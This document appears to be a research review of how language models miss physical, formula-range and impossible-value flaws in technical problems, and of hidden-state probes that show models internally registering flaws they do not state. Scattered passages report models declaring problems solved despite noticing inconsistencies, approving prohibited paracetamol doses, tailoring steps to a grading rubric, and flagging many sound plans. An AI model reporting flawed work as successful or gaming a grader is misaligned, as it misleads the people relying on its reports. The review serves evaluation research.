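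| The right formula alone | DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same 17 | from 23% to 97% |

A bare warning means the model doesn't have to notice for itself that a formula is out of range, but the warning helped far less than stating the right formula. This suggests that noticing isn't the main obstacle. Arithmetic isn't the obstacle either. When the problem stated the right formula, every open configuration's accuracy outside the range was within 14 points of its accuracy inside it, and some configurations did better outside.

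Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash a handbook that included the right formula raised its score by 31 points, and pointing to the formula raised it by another 43. So even when the formula was available, the model often failed to pick it out. The test covered only 17 mechanisms and one model with thinking off, so the sizes of these gains may differ for other models or mechanisms.

Some small models do seem to lack the formula. Qwen3-8B gave no correct answer to the out-of-range problems for 14 mechanisms in 1,280 attempts at each. Its rare successes on other mechanisms were often luck, since only about half of those programs still gave the right answer when the researchers reran them with new numbers. But Ran and colleagues point out that a model may have learned a formula and fail to retrieve it. The 11-point gain that Qwen3.5-9B made from recalling formulas first fits that explanation. Later training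 on a few worked examples also fixed Qwen3-8B's failures on some of the mechanisms it had rarely solved.

### Why judging a formula invalid did not stop its use

In another experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to state, along with each program, whether the standard formula was valid. It answered "no" for 32% of problems outside the formula's range and 6% of those inside it, so its judgement was informative, though it missed most of the violations. The judgement had no visible effect on the errors. On out-of-range problems, 52% of its wrong answers matched the standard formula when it had called the formula valid, compared with 53% when it had called it invalid.

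Asking the models to judge the formula's validity first, in a separate round, did not help either. This was partly because the three models tested called the formula invalid in only 1.6% to 18.1% of problems outside its range, so acting on those judgements could not have raised overall accuracy by more than that. But even on the problems that DeepSeek V4 Flash had flagged, reminding it of its verdict changed accuracy by only 2.5 points (95% interval −1.9 to 8.4).

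The most likely explanation is that labeling a formula invalid doesn't provide a replacement. The program still needs an equation, and the familiar one is the easiest to write. An engineer might use it too, but would note next to the result that the formula was applied outside its valid range.

Missing knowledge does not explain every case. One trap problem in AtmosCoder-Bench gives a heat flux of 0.67 K m/s averaged over a layer of air, but the speed to be calculated depends on the flux at the ground. The flux falls linearly to zero at the top of the layer, so the ground value is twice the average, or 1.34 K m/s. In one run, GPT-5.5 correctly described 0.67 as the layer average in a code comment, then put it into the correct formula as the ground value without doubling it. It got 2.80 m/s instead of 3.53 m/s.

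DeepSeek V4 Flash did something similar with thinking on. The problem asked how winds at 80° N spread and rotate, and that close to the pole, the answer depends on the Earth's curvature. The model's program listed the latitude and the Earth's radius as inputs, marked them "not needed", and used flat-surface formulas. In both cases the relevant fact was in the program but had no effect on the calculation. Ran and colleagues found the flat-surface answer in 12 of 27 runs, across six configurations.

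### Plausibility in hypersonic heating calculations

Choosing the wrong formula can have serious consequences in the design of heat shields for vehicles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. In *TPS-CalcBench*, Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) tested language models on 420 heating and airflow problems from a graduate textbook. They scored the final number and, separately, eight aspects of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. One aspect, physical plausibility, is whether the intermediate and final values make sense under the stated conditions. It is meant to catch errors such as treating air as a perfect gas at 22 times the speed of sound.

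GPT-5.2 averaged 1.79 for plausibility and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.04. Each model's score for choosing the right formula was close to its plausibility score, at 1.86 and 1.11 respectively. Choosing the wrong formula was also the most common error label, at about 18% of the total. Access to a Python calculator did not change the formula scores, which agrees with Ran and colleagues' finding that arithmetic is not the main difficulty.

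One problem requires a proof that the pressure on a body, suitably scaled, stops depending on speed at very high speeds. GPT-5.2 based its proof on a theory of small disturbances that is valid only up to about three times the speed of sound. The proof reached the required conclusion, so checking the conclusion alone would have missed the error. For five of the six models with a full breakdown, 12% to 14% of replies combined a good answer with a low reasoning score. That figure includes replies whose only fault was a poor explanation, so it overstates how often a wrong formula gave a right answer.

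Zheng and colleagues then told models to follow seven steps, starting with the flow conditions and the range of each formula, and including a plausibility check near the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5's plausibility score rose from 1.41 to 1.74, but its formula score rose only from 1.62 to 1.64. Like the bare warnings in the atmospheric study, the instruction to check the range did little to improve the choice of formula. The steps closely follow the scoring rubric, so some of the gain may come from models writing what the judge looks for.

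A search tool with 847 equations, each labelled with its range of validity, helped more, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score from 71.8 to 79.4 out of 100. The tool drew partly on the textbook that supplied the problems, so the gain will probably be smaller in engineering practice.

The exact scores may be unreliable. An AI model assigned them, and it agreed least with a human expert on plausibility. The paper also gives conflicting model counts, describing 13 tested models but then ranking 12 and excluding six.

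Even with a better judge, a plausibility check would also miss wrong answers that look reasonable. It catches a negative temperature or an absurd heat load, but 5.35 W/m² is a plausible forcing, and only the condition attached to the formula shows that the value is wrong.

### Similar results in other engineering fields

In structural mechanics, Yang and Wang found that 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard problems. Scores ranged from 0 to 25 out of 25 on problems where the model must first work out which physical state applies, though several models did very well.

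The same pattern appears in thermodynamics over a longer period. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) describes a test of 50 undergraduate questions on which the best model of the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 82%. Models did well on many textbook cases but were unreliable at recognising when a process runs at a finite rate and is therefore irreversible.

A harder test followed in March 2026. Düzkar (2026), in *ThermoQA*, gave six models 293 problems on steam, refrigerants and engine cycles. Some involve compressing air in a gas turbine. If the air's specific heat (the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree) stays constant, the ideal temperature ratio is

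T₂/T₁ = (p₂/p₁)^((k−1)/k),

where p is pressure and k is the ratio of two specific heats. Over the temperature range of a real turbine k changes, and the problems said so explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept using the constant-k formula anyway and scored 69.7% and 48.4% on the two types of cycle affected. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93.7% on a group that included both. These scores give partial credit for intermediate steps, so they are not shares of problems solved.

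Linear interpolation also has a range of validity. It is usually accurate enough between neighbouring entries in a steam table, but not near water's critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable and the properties change too sharply. At 402 °C and 25.3 MPa, one model gave an enthalpy (a measure of energy content) of 1,887 kJ/kg, 27% below the true value of 2,586 kJ/kg. Düzkar attributes the error to interpolation between memorised table values that lie too far apart.

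In preliminary runs, Düzkar also let the models call CoolProp, a program that calculates fluid properties. Scores on property lookups rose to nearly 100%, but scores on whole engine cycles hardly changed, because the models still had to choose the equations.

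## Experimental plans that break physical limits

An experimental plan can be impossible even when every number in it looks ordinary, because two settings may break a physical limit only in combination. The two settings often appear in different paragraphs of the plan. Liu and colleagues built PhysDox around such plans, all of them for measuring signals from the body.

### Ordinary settings that do not fit together

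In the PhysDox plan that samples a muscle signal too slowly, a recorder takes 500 samples a second of a signal with components up to 500 Hz. To see what goes wrong, consider a component at 400 Hz. The recorder takes sample number n at n/500 seconds, when the component has the value

cos(2π × 400n/500) = cos(2π × 100n/500).

The two sides are equal because 0.8n cycles and 0.2n cycles add up to n whole cycles. Every sample of the 400 Hz component therefore matches a sample of a 100 Hz one, and no later processing can tell them apart, a problem called aliasing. Filtering out everything above 250 Hz before recording would prevent the false components but also discard half the frequency range. Keeping the full range requires slightly more than 1,000 samples a second, because at exactly 1,000 every sample could fall where a 500 Hz wave crosses zero.

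A rate of 500 samples a second is high enough for other signals. Another PhysDox plan uses it for an electrocardiogram filtered to below 150 Hz, which requires only a rate above 300 samples a second. Checking the sampling rate alone can't distinguish the two plans.

A plan to measure heartbeat by radar has a metal plate in the signal's path, but this flaw takes more reading to find. The equipment list includes a metal plate among wires, pliers and adapters, and a later paragraph puts "the 5 mm plate" between the radar and the person. If the plate is aluminium, a 77 GHz wave loses 63% of its strength in every 0.3 micrometres of metal, and the plate is about 17,000 times that thick. No signal reaches the chest, yet the plan's promised average heart-rate error is below 2 beats a minute.

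### How well models find the flaws

Of the 683 plans in the expert-labelled set, 232 are valid, 74 have a minor issue and 377 have a fatal flaw. Two specialists labelled each plan independently and agreed on 91.4%, and a senior expert settled the rest. The fatal flaws fall into 12 groups, and the largest is sampling, with 67 plans. A few groups are not strictly physical, such as the group of 33 plans that would be clinically unsafe.

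Liu and colleagues gave the plans to six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, and two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and MiMo v2.5. Each model answered in four ways: directly, with step-by-step reasoning, by a vote over three answers, and with a report from an automatic rule checker that covered some of the limits.

The main score, macro-F1, starts with each of the three labels separately. Precision, P, is the share of plans given a label that deserve it, and recall, R, is the share of plans deserving the label that receive it. The two combine into

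F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 values, so the 74 minor cases count as much as the 377 fatal ones. A program that called every plan fatal would be right 55.2% of the time. Its F1 for the fatal label would be 2 × 0.552/1.552 = 0.711, but its F1 for the other two would be zero, giving a macro-F1 of only 23.7 out of 100.

The best setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting, scored 53.0. A simple rule based on keywords scored 43.0, but Liu and colleagues tuned its threshold on the test labels, so it would do worse in practice. Six of the 24 combinations of model and prompt scored below the keyword rule, including all four with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 with voting caught 83.8% of the fatal plans, more than any other setting, but it scored badly because it also called many sound or nearly sound plans fatal.

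DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting missed 20.2% of the fatal plans, or 76 of 377. The average miss rate over all 24 settings was 41.6%. With the rule checker's report, five of the six models caught a smaller share of the fatal plans than when they answered directly. Perhaps the models treated a report that listed no problem as a sign that there was none.

On average, four of the models gave 20.85% of valid plans a minor or fatal label, but this false-alarm rate conflicts with the main results. In those results, DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting labelled 426 plans correctly, of which 301 were fatal, so at most 125 were valid. The false-alarm table lists 158 correctly labelled valid plans for the same setting. All 16 settings in that table show the same conflict, and the main results imply an average false-alarm rate of at least 52%. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Until the conflict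 is resolved, 20.85% is best read as a low estimate.

### Overlooked or played down

Two annotators read the 76 misses from the best setting. In 41 (54%), the model never addressed the limit. In the other 35 (46%), it identified the problem but understated its severity, for example by calling a sampling violation "suboptimal".

The model labelled about 20 of the 76 plans valid and gave the rest the "minor issue" label. So at least 21 of the 41 plans whose fatal flaw it overlooked must have received that label for some other reason. Such a warning may be worse than none for someone about to run the experiment, because fixing the minor issue would leave the fatal one in place.

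Missing knowledge explains some of these failures, but probably not most. When Liu and colleagues told the same model that a plan was fatal and asked which of the 12 limits it broke, the model identified the right one for 53.9% of the plans it had missed, compared with about 8% expected from random guessing. Here the model only had to identify the fault, whereas a model warned about the atmospheric formulas still had to supply a replacement.

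Comparing the models with people shows which limits cause the most trouble.

| Flaw in the plan | Experts | People without training | Average of model settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate too low | 98.5% | 17.9% | 53.2% |
| Signal too weak against the noise | 96.3% | 55.6% | 34.9% |
| Impossible accuracy claimed | 100% | 88.9% | 47.5% |
| Sensor on the wrong part of the body | 100% | 92.1% | 75.0% |
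| Material blocks the radar | 100% | 81.8% | 93.2% |

The percentages are the shares of fatal plans each group caught. Models easily beat untrained people on sampling, which takes technical knowledge. They did far worse on impossible accuracy, such as a claim to measure blood pressure to 0.01 mmHg without calibration. But these figures cover only fatal plans, so the untrained people may simply have been more suspicious of every plan.

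### Does a polished plan hide its flaw?

Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to what they call scaffold bias, in which a model judges that an experiment will work because the procedure looks complete and expert, with named instruments, standard filters and familiar statistics. The radar plan fits this explanation well. It has three radar units, medical reference sensors and a full chain of signal processing, but none of these makes radar work through a metal plate.

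The main statistical support comes from ranking the 12 limits by how implicit they are, meaning how many parts of a plan a reader must connect to see the problem. Models trailed experts by an average of 49.6 percentage points on the six most implicit limits and 24.2 points on the six most explicit. The rank correlation between implicitness and the miss rate was 0.81.

This support is weaker than it looks. The figure of 24.2 is exactly the average of the six smallest gaps in the published results, so the "explicit" half of the ranking must be the six limits on which models came closest to experts. A random choice of six would match them once in 924 times. The six largest gaps average 48.0, slightly less than the 49.6 reported. Liu and colleagues state that they fixed the ranking before testing any model, and implicitness may predict the misses that well. But they don't print the ranking, so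 readers can't check it.

Even if models' errors correlated perfectly with how implicit a limit is, that would not show that the plan's completeness causes them. A limit that requires connecting distant parts of a text is harder to check in any plan. Long plans may also make the decisive detail harder to find. A model that identifies a flaw but labels it minor may be applying the labels differently from the experts, for example because a sampling rate is easy to raise.

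Liu and colleagues did not vary how complete the plans were, so they did not test scaffold bias directly. A direct test would put the same flaw into a full plan and into a rough outline that keeps the relevant settings. If scaffold bias is real, models should miss the flaw more often in the full plan, even when both versions are equally long. Without such a test, scaffold bias is a reasonable hypothesis that fits the examples.

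Every prompt in PhysDox also signals that the plan may be faulty, because it offers the labels valid, minor and fatal. The scores therefore measure how well models audit a plan when asked. They don't show whether a model would point out a wrong sampling rate when a researcher only wants help with the analysis code. Models probably object less often unprompted, since asking them to check for errors greatly raised their detection rates in the premise-critique benchmark.

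Newer models still miss many faulty laboratory procedures and wrongly flag many sound ones. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,649 biology protocols, some with planted errors. GPT-6 Luna caught 75.2% of the faulty protocols but flagged 42.8% of the sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 75.5% and flagged 50.0%. A much smaller model that Shao and colleagues trained for the task caught 79.6% and flagged 9.4% of the sound ones, so models can learn the task, at least for errors planted in the same way. The errors include wrong materials and missing steps as well as wrong values, so these rates do not describe numerical errors alone.

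A planted value can look normal. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an incubation at 37 °C is changed to 4 °C. That is a normal refrigerator temperature, and it is wrong here only because of the purpose of the step.

### Impossible values in medicine

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) took medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly and changed one vital sign, laboratory result or dose in each to an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48 °C or a breathing rate of 128 a minute. They added an answer option stating that the text contains false or impossible information, and counted only that option as correct. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 100 altered questions and judged 97% of them valid.

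Under this rule, a model fails if it corrects an impossible value without saying so, for example by reading 48 °C as 38 °C and then picking the right treatment. But the extra option also hints at the flaw, and because it appears only in questions with an impossible value, the test cannot measure false alarms.

Pan and colleagues call impossible values "highly effective" at causing errors, but their headline result, that 94% of previously correct answers failed, doesn't isolate the effect of such values. A program altered each question for up to five rounds, using six kinds of alteration alone or combined, and stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. In a second test, which used open-ended health questions and three kinds of alteration, the six best models failed in 76% of cases on average. A failure there meant breaking a grading criterion that the model had met before, so a reply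 that questioned the temperature could still fail if it left out the required advice. Neither figure measures how often models accept impossible values without comment. The models, such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025.

Doses above the limit on a package are possible but break an operating rule. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from the discussion site Reddit. Eight models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total matched a daily limit of 4,000 mg. Each dose was twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg, which the model overlooked.

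Kousar and colleagues did not test the same question at different doses. Many of the prohibited cases depend on timing or on combining products, so the approval rates don't measure how models respond to the size of a dose. The researchers also asked the models directly whether the dose was allowed, so this is another test of auditing.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI graders that score medical benchmarks by changing doses in finished answers. These graders check an answer against a list of criteria. Dosage errors were among the hardest to detect, because a grader can catch a wrong dose only if a criterion specifies the right one. In one illustration, a dose 100 times too high left the score practically unchanged. A medical model could therefore accept or produce an impossible dose and still score well.

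The graders gave some altered answers the same score as the originals. Checking each claim in these answers against web searches worked better, flagging the planted error in about 78% of them. But this method also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and Farrow and colleagues could not tell how many of those were real mistakes.

We found no direct test with impossible values in chemistry, such as a reaction yield of 130%, but a fuller search of the chemistry literature might find one.

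## What models represent before they answer an impossible question

When a model answers an impossible question, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the flaw or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can look for the difference in open models, which anyone can download, by reading the numbers the model computes before it starts its answer.

### Hidden states and directions

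A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer of the model in turn updates all the lists, adding information from earlier tokens. Researchers usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt because it can contain information from the whole prompt and the model uses it to predict the first token of the reply.

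To see whether impossible prompts leave a mark, researchers average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Three answerable prompts give (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and three impossible ones give (2, 2), (6, 7) and (7, 9). The averages are (2, 2) and (5, 6), so the difference of means is

d = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4).

This is the "direction" d from answerable to impossible, and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Multiplying each of a prompt's numbers by the matching number in d, adding the products and dividing by 5 gives the prompt's score. The answerable prompts score 1.4, 3.6 and 3.4, and the impossible ones score 2.8, 9.2 and 11.4.

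The AUC is again the chance that a random impossible prompt scores higher than a random answerable one. Here that happens in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Real studies calculate the direction from some prompts and the AUC from others, because when each prompt has thousands of numbers, some direction will separate almost any two small groups.

Cosine similarity measures whether two directions point the same way:

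cos(d, e) = (d₁e₁ + d₂e₂) / (length of d × length of e).

The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 for e = (4, 3), so the two vectors are nearly parallel, and 0 for e = (4, −3), so they are at a right angle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, and their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016.

### A direction for formally impossible prompts

Du and Hu built 800 pairs of mathematics prompts and 800 pairs of Python prompts. Both prompts in a pair use the same kind of operation, but only one has an answer. The impossible prompts include 84 ÷ 0, the arcsine of 2, and adding the number 5 to the word "hello". The answerable and impossible prompts are practically the same length, so length alone can't separate them in a model's hidden states.

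Prompts also differ in topic, wording and format, so Du and Hu found the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary most and removed those components from every hidden state before taking the difference of means. Across 11 open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting direction had a mean AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.907 without the removal.

The direction separated impossible prompts from answerable ones with an AUC of 0.96, but hard answerable prompts from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61, so it isn't just a measure of difficulty. It also appears before instruction tuning. In six models trained only to predict text, the mean AUC on the mathematics prompts was 0.977.

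The average hides large differences between kinds of impossibility. The ranges below cover eight models.

| What makes the prompt impossible | Example | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of a negative number | √−9 in the reals | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.970 to 1.000 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.674 to 0.870 |
| Matrix without an inverse | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.552 to 0.958 |
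| Missing list position in Python | position 10 in a list of three | 0.584 to 0.978 |

In the first two rows, the flaw is visible in the prompt as a minus sign under a root or a zero after a division sign, so the direction may partly reflect these symbols. Recognizing that the matrix has no inverse takes a short calculation, 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0, and Mistral-7B's AUC on that problem was 0.554, little better than chance. But the need for calculation doesn't explain every weak result, because several models also scored poorly on Python expressions that call a function the object doesn't have, and spotting that error takes knowledge of Python but no arithmetic.

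A readable signal did not reliably lead to an objection. Du and Hu labelled replies from four models, and between 31% and 58% of the replies to impossible prompts acknowledged the problem, depending on the model and the field. Each of the eight combinations of model and field included 50 impossible prompts, and none drew an explicit "I cannot answer".

Du and Hu suspected that the signal does not feed into the mechanism behind safety refusals. To test this, they computed a second direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.087 (an angle of about 85 degrees), which is larger than random directions would give but still very small. They computed a third direction by comparing impossible prompts whose replies acknowledged the invalidity with those that the model simply answered. The impossibility direction was closer to this one, with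 a mean cosine of 0.40, though individual values ranged from 0.16 to 0.59.

Du and Hu also tested whether the models use the direction, since separating two groups doesn't prove that they do. When they added the direction to the hidden states while the models wrote, the models more often called answerable problems invalid. When they subtracted it, the models more often gave ordinary answers to impossible problems that they had previously flagged. In Mistral-7B, both changes had the expected effects for mathematics and code, 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of random directions. The other three models responded less consistently, and strong changes often turned their text into gibberish.

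The direction therefore influences replies in at least some models. But adding it to every prompt would produce false alarms, because it makes models more likely to reject valid problems too. Most of the labels used to measure these effects came from AI models, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases.

### Does a safety refusal share the same signal?

Son and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result with 213 sets of four questions. In their worked example, the four questions ask for the phone number of:

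- a character in a novel;
- a named resident of the user's building;
- the Library of Congress;
- the building's management office.

A model should decline the first because the person doesn't exist and the second to protect privacy. The other two are harmless controls, one for each refusal.

Subtracting a model's representation of each control from its representation of the matching refused question gives a direction for knowledge refusal and a direction for safety refusal. The cosine similarity between the two directions rose through the early layers and peaked between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. Three of these were standard releases, and three were versions the researchers had trained further to refuse. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, had similarities of 0.78 and 0.72.

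Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. These values follow from the cosine between the directions, so they aren't further evidence. A cosine of 0.794 gives a component of √((1 + 0.794)/2) = 0.95, and even two perpendicular directions would give 0.71.

In the transfer test, a classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was also right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared part, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later stage that assesses whether an answer exists. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge classifier learned cues to made-up names, which don't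 help with real people.

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the cosine.

| | Du and Hu | Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why there is no answer | a rule of mathematics or Python forbids one | the subject is fictional or unverifiable |
| Typical reply | an answer, or a note that the expression is invalid | a refusal |
| Controls for the safety direction | harmless prompts in general | a close rewording of each unsafe question |
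| Treatment of hidden states | 100 main directions removed | none removed |
| Cosine | 0.087 on average | 0.70 to 0.79 at the best layer |

Son and colleagues kept a set of questions only if all six models refused both questions that they should refuse and answered both controls, so their directions include whatever precedes a refusal. Translated into words, the shared direction was closer to "sorry" and "regret" than to "yes" and "sure". Du and Hu derived their main direction by comparing impossible with possible prompts, regardless of how the model replied. Their direction for replies that acknowledge invalidity is more comparable to Son and colleagues' directions, but its cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction was still only 0.08. Those replies mostly explained the flaw and did not apologise for declining, so they may involve a different process.

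The controls may also have raised Son and colleagues' cosine. In the phone-number example, both refused questions concern a named person and both controls concern an institution. The instructions for generating controls favoured public institutions in both cases, so part of the shared direction could represent the difference between people and institutions. A separate set of 125 matched examples gave a cosine of 0.76, which makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of the first set but doesn't rule out a contrast common to both sets.

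The cosine between two directions can change drastically if a researcher removes other directions before measuring it. For example, the cosine between (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) is 4/5 = 0.8. If the first coordinate represents the format of the question, removing it leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

Something similar happened in Du and Hu's data. When the main directions were not removed, the cosine between impossibility and safety refusal averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 for Gemma-3-4B on code, as high as in the other study. About 81% of this overlap lay in the removed part. Du and Hu attribute it to topic, format and sentence structure, which is plausible. But that part could also include a general tendency to decline, and the removal would then hide it.

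The safety direction alone separated answerable from impossible mathematics prompts with a mean AUC of 0.834, so it is informative about impossibility even though the cosine is small.

Both results can therefore be right, but the available data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the questions and how much from the method. To find out, researchers would have to test the same models on formal impossibilities, fictional subjects and unsafe requests, with equally close controls, and report the cosine with and without the removal.

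### Recognising an unsolvable problem and saying so

A model may internally represent a flaw in a problem without mentioning it in its reply. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to measure the internal representation and the reply separately in seven open models. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by deleting necessary information or adding a contradiction.

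The researchers trained two simple classifiers on the hidden states. The "knowledge" classifier predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the "verbalization" classifier predicts whether the written reply treats it as solvable. An AI judge labeled the replies, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a set of 100 (Cohen's kappa 0.94). Unlike Du and Hu, the researchers read the hidden states at 20 points spread over the model's reasoning or reply, so most readings come after the model has started writing.

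The knowledge classifier's AUC ranged from 0.655 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.872 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length. The verbalization classifier had a higher AUC in every model, from 0.831 to 0.937, as expected, since a half-written reply already contains clues to its verdict. The cosine similarity between the two classifiers' directions ranged from 0.255 to 0.647, so the directions partly overlap.

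One problem asks how many license plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must also be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170. The knowledge classifier nevertheless labelled the problem unsolvable, while the verbalization classifier correctly predicted that the model would answer. The model's answer is wrong on any reading, but the example is imperfect because "none" is a reasonable answer when the conditions contradict each other.

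Hints mainly changed the verdict that models gave. When the prompt said that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization classifier changed its prediction for 27% to 55% of the unsolvable problems, while only the knowledge classifier changed its prediction for 8% to 13%. A hint may make a model more likely to report a flaw that it had already represented internally, which could explain why asking models to check for errors raised their detection rates so much in the premise-critique benchmark.

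The classifier is trained on the correct labels, so it shows only that the hidden states contain some information related to solvability, which is less than "knowledge" implies. Deleting information also shortens a problem, and length can be a strong cue. In a set of school mathematics problems from *AbstentionBench*, Du and Hu found that length alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly. After they matched the lengths, their method's AUC was 0.799. Xiros and colleagues do not report controlling for length.

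Pushing the hidden states along these directions increased correct rejections in two Qwen3 models. The push had to be limited to points where the knowledge classifier already indicated a flaw, because without that limit the smaller model rejected more than half of the solvable problems. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same method changed the hidden states but had no measurable effect on replies.

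Models may answer despite such a signal partly because it comes too late. In an example from *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Qwen 3.5 4B receives an unanswerable question, and a signal to abstain appears in its later layers, after the earlier layers have built up too strong a commitment to answer. Fable 5.1's reply about the lifted beam shows a similar gap in its text, since it pointed out the inconsistency but still reported the problem as solved.

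In a second study, *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) examined whether the gap depends on language. They translated the problems into French and Greek and tested six open models, including one adapted to French and one to Greek. A single solvability classifier trained on all available languages did about as well as, or better than, separate classifiers for each. The signal was somewhat weaker in Greek than in English, by 2.8 to 7.9 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) in the four models with a statistically clear difference. This mostly shared signal suggests that the classifier relies on more than particular English words, but it could still be using numbers and problem length, which translation preserves fairly well.

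The title refers to how often the classifier and the written verdict agreed. For Qwen3-4B, agreement was 69% in English and 73% in Greek, even though the model solved more problems in English. But the difference was about one point for Gemma 4 31B, and agreement for Llama-3.1-8B was higher in English (54%) than in Greek (50%). These results are weak evidence for a general rule that models' written verdicts reflect their internal state less reliably in their strongest language.

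Allowing the answer "unsolvable" made a much larger difference, raising Gemma's agreement with the classifier from 27% to 76% on unsolvable English problems. But if the classifier correctly labels most of these problems unsolvable, agreement will rise whenever the model rejects more of them, whatever the reason.

Hidden states don't always beat simpler methods. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that, in a test with recipes, a model's own statements about which ingredients it would avoid were 87.8% accurate, better than any classifier using its hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with features of the prompt, such as its category, for predicting whether a model would answer correctly. The hidden states added about 3 percentage points or less. A study of impossible values should therefore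 also test how well prompt features or the model's own statements predict its behavior.

### Limits that a model must first calculate

None of these studies tests a physical limit. A model can recognize division by zero directly from the prompt, but to judge a beam's load factor it needs the collapse factor, which it may not have calculated by the time it finishes reading. The weak results for matrices without an inverse suggest the signal could be faint in such cases, although the AUC of 0.958 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model shows that some models can complete a short calculation before they write.

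The closest evidence from physics concerns irrelevant details. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave models sets of four problems that differ in one quantity that doesn't affect the answer. In one set, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s and the laboratory floor measures 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct kinetic energy, 36 J, every time, but the probability it assigned to this answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest and largest floor.

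In half of the 140 sets, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. A classifier using the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted which sets these were with an AUC of 0.760. A simpler classifier using only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, and the difference was not statistically clear. Hidden states can therefore help predict how a model will handle a physics problem, but every problem in this test was solvable, so the result may not apply to impossible ones.

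Success on one kind of unanswerable question also doesn't guarantee success on another. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, detected ambiguous questions from the hidden states of eight open models with an average macro-F1 of 78.6 out of 100, but scored only 39.4 when sorting questions into nine types. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that signals carry over only partly between questions that lack information, passages that lack the answer and questions that nobody can answer. Classifiers trained on single questions also failed to transfer to conversations at the layers where they had worked best.

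These studies are also limited to models with at most 70 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't read the hidden states of GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models that Yang and Wang tested.

Yang and Wang's later set of beams and disks would suit a direct test, because the stated load or speed alone barely distinguishes its valid problems from its flawed ones. Researchers could read an open model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, and again after the model has written down the limit. If a signal of the violation appeared only at the second point, the model would have needed the written calculation to detect it. If the signal was already present at the end of the prompt and the model still reported "solved", the failure would resemble the one Du and Hu describe. An open model from their paired study, gpt-oss-120b, is a natural candidate.

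## Whether refusal training carries over to technical problems

Developers can train a model to decline questions that have no answer. Researchers have tried this mainly on mathematics puzzles and general knowledge, so its value for problems such as an overloaded beam or a misused formula depends on how well the training carries over. It could carry over to other subjects, such as from algebra to medicine, or to other kinds of flaw, such as from a missing number to an impossible one. A model that already recognises a flaw could also learn to report it in its status. The evidence for these three possibilities is quite different.

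### Why models learn to guess

Suppose that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for declining. The average reward for answering then depends on how likely the model is to be right and on the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Chance of being right | Answering, if a wrong answer earns 0 | Answering, if a wrong answer costs 1 | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
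| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0% (flawed problem) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

When wrong answers are not penalized, a model never scores better by declining than by guessing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this incentive and credits the argument to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025).

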